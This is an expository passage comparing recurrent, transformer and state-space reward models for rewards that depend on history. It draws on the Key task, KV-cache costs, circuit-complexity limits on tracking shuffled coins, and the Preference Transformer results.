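Here $G$ is the label for a whole trajectory, and $\delta$ is the rule that updates the hidden state. The hidden state may be a fact about the environment that the agent's state omits, or the mood of the person watching. It can't affect the environment's next state.

In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state contains only the agent's position, so the reward at the same treasure-zone position can be either 1 or 0.

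Early and colleagues' reward model uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the hidden state to keep and how much to overwrite. At each step, the LSTM combines the agent's position with the old hidden state to produce a new one, and a small output network turns the result into a predicted reward. Training reduces the squared error between the sum of these predicted rewards and the trajectory's label. Although the network receives no explicit information about the key, when they plotted the two-number hidden state of their best model, the steps before and after the agent collected the key formed separate groups.

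They also tested an older design that reads one score from the final hidden state, much as a language reward model reads one score at the last token. To get step rewards from this design, they computed a score after every step and took the differences between consecutive scores. The table gives the mean squared errors on the Key task, averaged over ten runs:

| Reward model | Error in the total | Error in the step rewards |
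|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, one score at the end | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, sum of step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, sum of step rewards, with the current step also sent straight to the output | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that gives one score at the end predicted the totals best, but its step rewards were on average hardly better than those of the model with no memory. This is the same problem as with partial responses in the previous section. All four models learned from labels for whole trajectories, so the better step rewards in the last two rows came from the network's design.

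The agent also uses the hidden state while it learns. After each step, the reward model updates the hidden state, appends it to the state the agent observes, and supplies the predicted reward. The predicted reward is Markovian relative to this enlarged state, which has only two more numbers than the original. This is like adding an order variable to the coffee robot's state, except that the network has to learn the variable from data.

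Agents that received the true reward but no hidden state performed poorly on these tasks. Agents that used the model in the last row came closest to those given both the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on two of the five tasks. In one of those two, a lunar lander had to rest on a pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state was easier to use than the true step counter, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped.

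Formulas, not people, generated all the labels in these experiments. Early and colleagues simulated labelling mistakes by swapping labels between trajectories. They had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best LSTM predicted as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. The one exception was predicting step rewards in a task with a timer.

### Stored keys and values

In a causal transformer, each layer computes three vectors at every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at position $t$ is compared with the keys at all positions up to $t$, and the layer then averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best:

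$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A small network then processes $o_t$, and the next layer repeats the procedure. In the museum example, the query at "Monday morning" could match the keys of "closes on Mondays" several hundred tokens earlier. After the last layer, the reward model turns the vector at the last token into a score.

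That last vector has a fixed size and determines the score, but the model can't process another token from it alone, because the new token has to attend to the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The counterpart to a recurrent model's hidden state is therefore the whole collection of keys and values, which the model extends with each new token.

Later tokens can't change earlier keys and values, so a system can store and reuse them. Deng and Raffel rely on this when they steer a language model with a reward model. For example, to score 20 candidate tokens at each of 100 steps, the reward model would process 2,000 tokens with stored keys and values, compared with about 101,000 if it reread the whole response for each candidate. Deng and Raffel note that the stored vectors take up GPU memory and slow down generation.

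A transformer with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, about the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, stores $2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144$ numbers for each token. At 16 bits per number, a response of 1,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte of memory. Many newer models let several attention heads share keys and values, which reduces the total but doesn't stop it from growing. An LSTM layer carries two vectors from step to step, so an LSTM with the same width and number of layers would store only as many numbers in total as the transformer stores for one token.

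The extra computation for attending to earlier tokens matters less at ordinary lengths. A transformer with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 14 billion operations for each new token, plus about half a million for every earlier token it attends to. The operations for earlier tokens add up to 14 billion only at about 27,000 tokens.

The transformer also has an advantage when the response is already complete, as it usually is when a reward model scores it. It can process all the tokens at once, one layer after another, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the transformer above needs 32 consecutive stages and the LSTM needs at least 1,000.

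| | LSTM reward model | Causal transformer reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fixed | Grows with every token |
| Cost of the next token | Fixed | Fixed part, plus a part that grows with the text |
| Consecutive stages for a finished response | At least one per token | One per layer |
| Access to early text | Only what the hidden state has kept | All text in the context window |
| Compact state for the agent | The hidden state | None that the model can update by itself |

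### What each model forgets

A fixed-size hidden state can distinguish only a limited number of prefixes. A state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. Recording an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so beyond about 4,200 tokens some different texts must share a hidden state. This limit is rough. Ordinary text is more predictable than arbitrary tokens, which can raise it, but trained networks use their bits much less efficiently than this calculation assumes, which can lower it.

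Whether the limit matters depends on the reward. The ten-item checklist needs ten bits, which a recurrent model could easily keep. A reward for quoting earlier text accurately may require keeping almost all of that text. A transformer can attend to the original wording if it is in the context window, but it may not have learned to.

Some recurrent models forget gradually. Linear state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, update their hidden state by the rule

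$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the current input and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Dadwal, in *The Illusion of State*, proves that when the update is stable, an input's influence after $k$ steps is of order $k^{m-1}\rho^k$. The number $\rho$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the transition matrix, and $m$ is the size of its dominant Jordan block, which is larger than 1 only if some components of the state feed into others in a way that no change of coordinates can separate.

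With $\rho = 0.99$ and $m = 1$, less than 1% of an input's influence remains after 500 steps. With $m = 2$, an extra factor of $k$ makes the influence grow for about 100 steps before it falls. A model with a diagonal transition matrix doesn't get this growth, because all its Jordan blocks have size 1. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, but its entries depend on the input, so the model can learn to make an input's influence decay very slowly when that input is useful later.

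Gradual forgetting would be a serious problem for the even-count reward, because the first token affects the reward as much as the last, however long the response is.

### Two ways to count ones

A recurrent network can compute the even-count reward for a response of any length by using one bit of its hidden state to simulate the two-state automaton described earlier.

A transformer has no such bit to update, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it can get the answer with one layer. The layer attends equally to every token, which gives the fraction of 1s. If 11 of 20 tokens are 1s, the fraction is 0.55. The small network after the attention step has to turn 0.55 into "odd", 0.6 into "even" and so on. In this construction, the network gets wider as responses get longer because there are more possible counts to tell apart. Neighbouring fractions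 also get closer together, so the numbers need more precision.

Counting works here because the order of the tokens doesn't matter. For rewards where it does, Liu and colleagues combine updates instead of states. For the text 1011, the four updates are flip, keep, flip and flip. The first round combines flip and keep into flip, and the last two flips into keep. The second round combines these results into flip, so the number of 1s is odd. Each round halves the number of updates, so 1,000 tokens take ten rounds. The method works for any finite automaton if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

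For many automata, including the one that tracks whether a count is even, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate the automaton on inputs of any length. This fails for automata whose state changes are too complicated to break down into counters and simple memories. The standard example is tracking the order of five objects as they are shuffled.

### Five coins

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example of a story in which five people each have a coin, all dimes except Carl's, and then make a series of trades. Suppose a response tells such a story and earns a reward of 1 if its last sentence correctly names the person who now has the odd coin.

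The smallest sufficient state during the trades has only five values, one for each person who could hold the odd coin. A recurrent network can update this state after every trade. A transformer has to account for the order of the trades as well as their number. If Carl starts with the odd coin and trades with Dan, and Dan then trades with Emma, Emma ends up with it. If those trades happen in the opposite order, Dan does.

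Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, gates that can count their inputs, and a size that grows only polynomially with the input length. Tracking the coins is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If it is larger, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the odd coin through stories of every length.

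Merrill and colleagues show that S4 and Mamba have the same limitation as transformers, even though they are recurrent. Their updates are linear, and S4 uses the same matrix at every step, while Mamba's matrices are diagonal. This allows the whole sequence to be computed in parallel, but it also puts the models in TC⁰. A linear model whose full matrix depends on the input doesn't have this limitation, nor does a recurrent network with nonlinear updates.

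These results depend on several assumptions:

| Network | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Liu and colleagues) | Layers grow with the logarithm of the length | Can track any finite automaton |
| Transformer (Liu and colleagues) | Fixed number of layers, polynomial width, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Can't track the coins at every length |
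| S4 and Mamba (Merrill and colleagues) | Fixed number of layers, the same precision, and TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Can't track the coins at every length |
| Nonlinear recurrent network, or linear one with full input-dependent matrices (Merrill and colleagues) | One layer, the same precision | Can track any finite automaton |

None of these limits applies to the even-count reward, which is in TC⁰. The size of the smallest sufficient state is a poor guide to what a transformer can compute. Tracking the odd coin requires only five classes, while checking whether the second half of a response repeats the first may require an enormous number. Yet a transformer can do that check by comparing the tokens directly.

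The impossibility results are about stories of unlimited length, so they don't show that a reward model with dozens of layers would fail on a story with 20 trades, or even 1,000. The task also becomes much easier if the response states who has the odd coin after every trade. The reward model can then check each statement against the one before it, all at the same time. A language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring could produce these statements itself.

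### What the networks learn

A network that can represent a solution may not learn it in training. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track 19 different automata over sequences of 100 symbols. The training data included the correct state after every symbol. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, even when the task was to track shuffles of five objects. But training was unstable, so the best run overstates typical performance.

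The transformers did much worse when the test sequences differed from the training data. For the even-count task, each training symbol was a 1 with probability one half, so almost every sequence contained between 30 and 70 1s. The transformers' accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed that probability and when they tested longer sequences. An LSTM remained perfect in both tests. The transformers had probably learned to count the 1s and then look up whether the count was even. Training would not have taught them the right answer for a count they had never seen, such as 90.

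The same thing could happen to a reward model trained mostly on short responses. It might keep an accurate running count in a 200-word answer but fail in a 2,000-word one, even though the prefix still contains all the relevant text.

Liu and colleagues also hid some of the correct states during training. As labels became rarer, the transformers could fail to learn to shuffle five objects, while the LSTM's accuracy stayed high. This result bears most directly on reward models, which usually receive one label for a whole response. Early and colleagues used a similar task, in which pressing a switch turns it on or off and each step earns a given number of points only if the switch is on. Their LSTMs learned to track the switch from total points alone in sequences of 10 to 20 steps, but the memoryless model failed.

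Transformers can learn to work step by step, using written states in place of a hidden state. Liu and colleagues trained them to write down each state before computing the next, and encouraged them to attend to recent text. These transformers were as accurate as the LSTM on longer sequences.

Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers each kind of network needed to reach 90% accuracy. At every sequence length they tried, one layer was enough for an ordinary recurrent network and for their linear model with full input-dependent matrices. On a version of the shuffling task, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences got longer. But these three also needed more layers on another task where order matters, even though that task is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't fully explain why they needed more layers. Either these networks can't represent everything in TC⁰, or training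 doesn't find the solutions that exist.

Mamba and S4 never needed more layers than the transformer on these two tasks, and often needed fewer. So although the theorem puts them in the same class as transformers, they can be somewhat better at tracking a state in practice.

### A direct comparison with human preferences

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared the two designs on reward learning. The researchers themselves watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots, each clip 100 steps long, and chose the better one. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each task, then trained three kinds of reward model on the same comparisons: a memoryless network, an LSTM based on the design of Early and colleagues, and their own transformer.

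Their transformer differs from a standard language reward model, because it doesn't read a single score at the end. A causal layer first produces a reward $\hat r_t$ for each step from the steps up to that point. A second attention layer, which can also look at later steps, gives each reward a weight $w_t$. The model then predicts the human choice from the weighted sum

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t .$$

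The weights let the model treat a few moments as decisive. In one clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in another when it flipped over. The LSTM and the memoryless model gave every step the same weight.

Next, Kim and colleagues labelled a fixed dataset of robot behaviour with each reward model and trained agents on it with implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded data without trying new actions. They used only $\hat r_t$, computed from the last 100 steps, and not the weights. The table shows average scores over eight runs, with the last column for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward.

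| Tasks | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (reaching a goal in a maze) | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion (hopping and walking) | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite (lifting a cube, moving a can) | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |

The transformer had the highest average in all three groups, and its advantage in the mazes was large. The LSTM scored higher on three of the twelve tasks, but only by about 6 points at most. These were both walking tasks and one of the lifting tasks. On that lifting task, the memoryless model scored slightly higher than both.

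The transformer also had learned weights, so either the architecture or the weights could explain its higher scores. An LSTM with learned weights, or a transformer without them, would better isolate the effect of the architecture.

The agents chose their actions from the robot's current state alone, without a hidden state from either reward model, although the rewards depended on earlier steps. This removed the main practical advantage that the LSTM had in Early and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues did try adding the reward predicted for the previous step to the agent's state, but that single number is a poor substitute for a hidden state. With this addition, the transformer averaged 37.79 in the mazes and 76.91 on locomotion, and the LSTM averaged 19.96 and 51.92. All four averages were lower than before, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a learning algorithm tuned for Markovian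 problems.

A second experiment replaced the human choices with those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher total benchmark reward. Those choices follow from a Markovian reward with equal weights, so a memoryless model should be able to fit them. Yet the transformer scored 50.00 in the mazes and the memoryless model scored 26.31. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history produced a reward that was easier to learn from. A higher score for a model with memory is therefore weak evidence that the underlying preferences depend on the past.

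The ranking of the other two models also depended on whether the labels came from a program or from people. With the program's labels, the LSTM had the highest average on locomotion, 85.56 against 80.10 for the transformer. In one of the mazes, the LSTM scored 67.00 with the program's labels and 20.13 with human ones. It could evidently learn a useful reward for that maze, but it didn't do so from the human comparisons.

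The paper's clearest case for memory is a robot that learned to do a double backflip in a single jump after 300 human comparisons. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned, which its current position doesn't show. An agent with a memoryless reward model failed to learn the double backflip.

*Uni-RLHF* (2024), a later benchmark for learning from human feedback, found a much smaller gap on locomotion between a memoryless reward model and a transformer. It used a different algorithm for learning from recorded data, conservative Q-learning. With one set of labels, apparently scripted, the memoryless model averaged 50.9 and the transformer 52.09. With another set, apparently from crowdworkers, the averages were 50.14 and 55.65.

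Even these averages depend heavily on a few unstable tasks. With the second set of labels, the transformer scored 52.97 on one hopping task and the memoryless model scored 1.8, but on a walking task the transformer scored 1.82 and the memoryless model scored 20.6. Given this benchmark, the 21-point gap on locomotion in Kim and colleagues' results looks less general. We can't tell from the benchmark results whether transformers are better than LSTMs, because they don't include an LSTM.

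### Why these results are hard to apply to text

The networks in the control experiments were trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues' main reward model had one causal layer and was trained on at most 1,000 comparisons. Their results therefore depend on how much each architecture can learn from few labels. A language reward model has less to learn from its comparisons, because its pretrained network already represents many texts with the same meaning as similar vectors.

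Pretraining would also confound a comparison between architectures. A reward model built on a large pretrained transformer would almost certainly outperform an LSTM trained from scratch, but mostly because of its pretraining. A fair test would compare the transformer with a recurrent language model of similar size, pretrained on the same text.

A memoryless baseline is also stronger in control than in text. A robot's state typically includes the positions and speeds of its joints, which is often enough to judge what it is doing, so a memoryless reward model can do reasonably well. A memoryless model of text that received only the latest token would be nearly useless. We therefore can't use the gap between models with and without memory in control to estimate the gap between two kinds of memory in text.

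Language models also have less need for a hidden state from the reward model. A robot that observes only its present state has no record of whether it has collected the key unless one is added to its input. A language model's prefix normally contains that kind of information. But if a system deletes old text from the context, a small state that records what the reward still depends on could help the agent, as a good summary does.

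No published experiment seems to compare otherwise matched transformer and recurrent reward models on language. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their more expressive linear models would work at the scale of large language models. A matched experiment could add the same scoring layer to a pretrained transformer and a pretrained state-space model, train both on the same comparisons of short responses, and test them on longer ones. Some test responses could contradict a detail from the opening, to test how well each model retains early text. Others could require keeping a running count or following a series of trades, to test whether each model can track a state.
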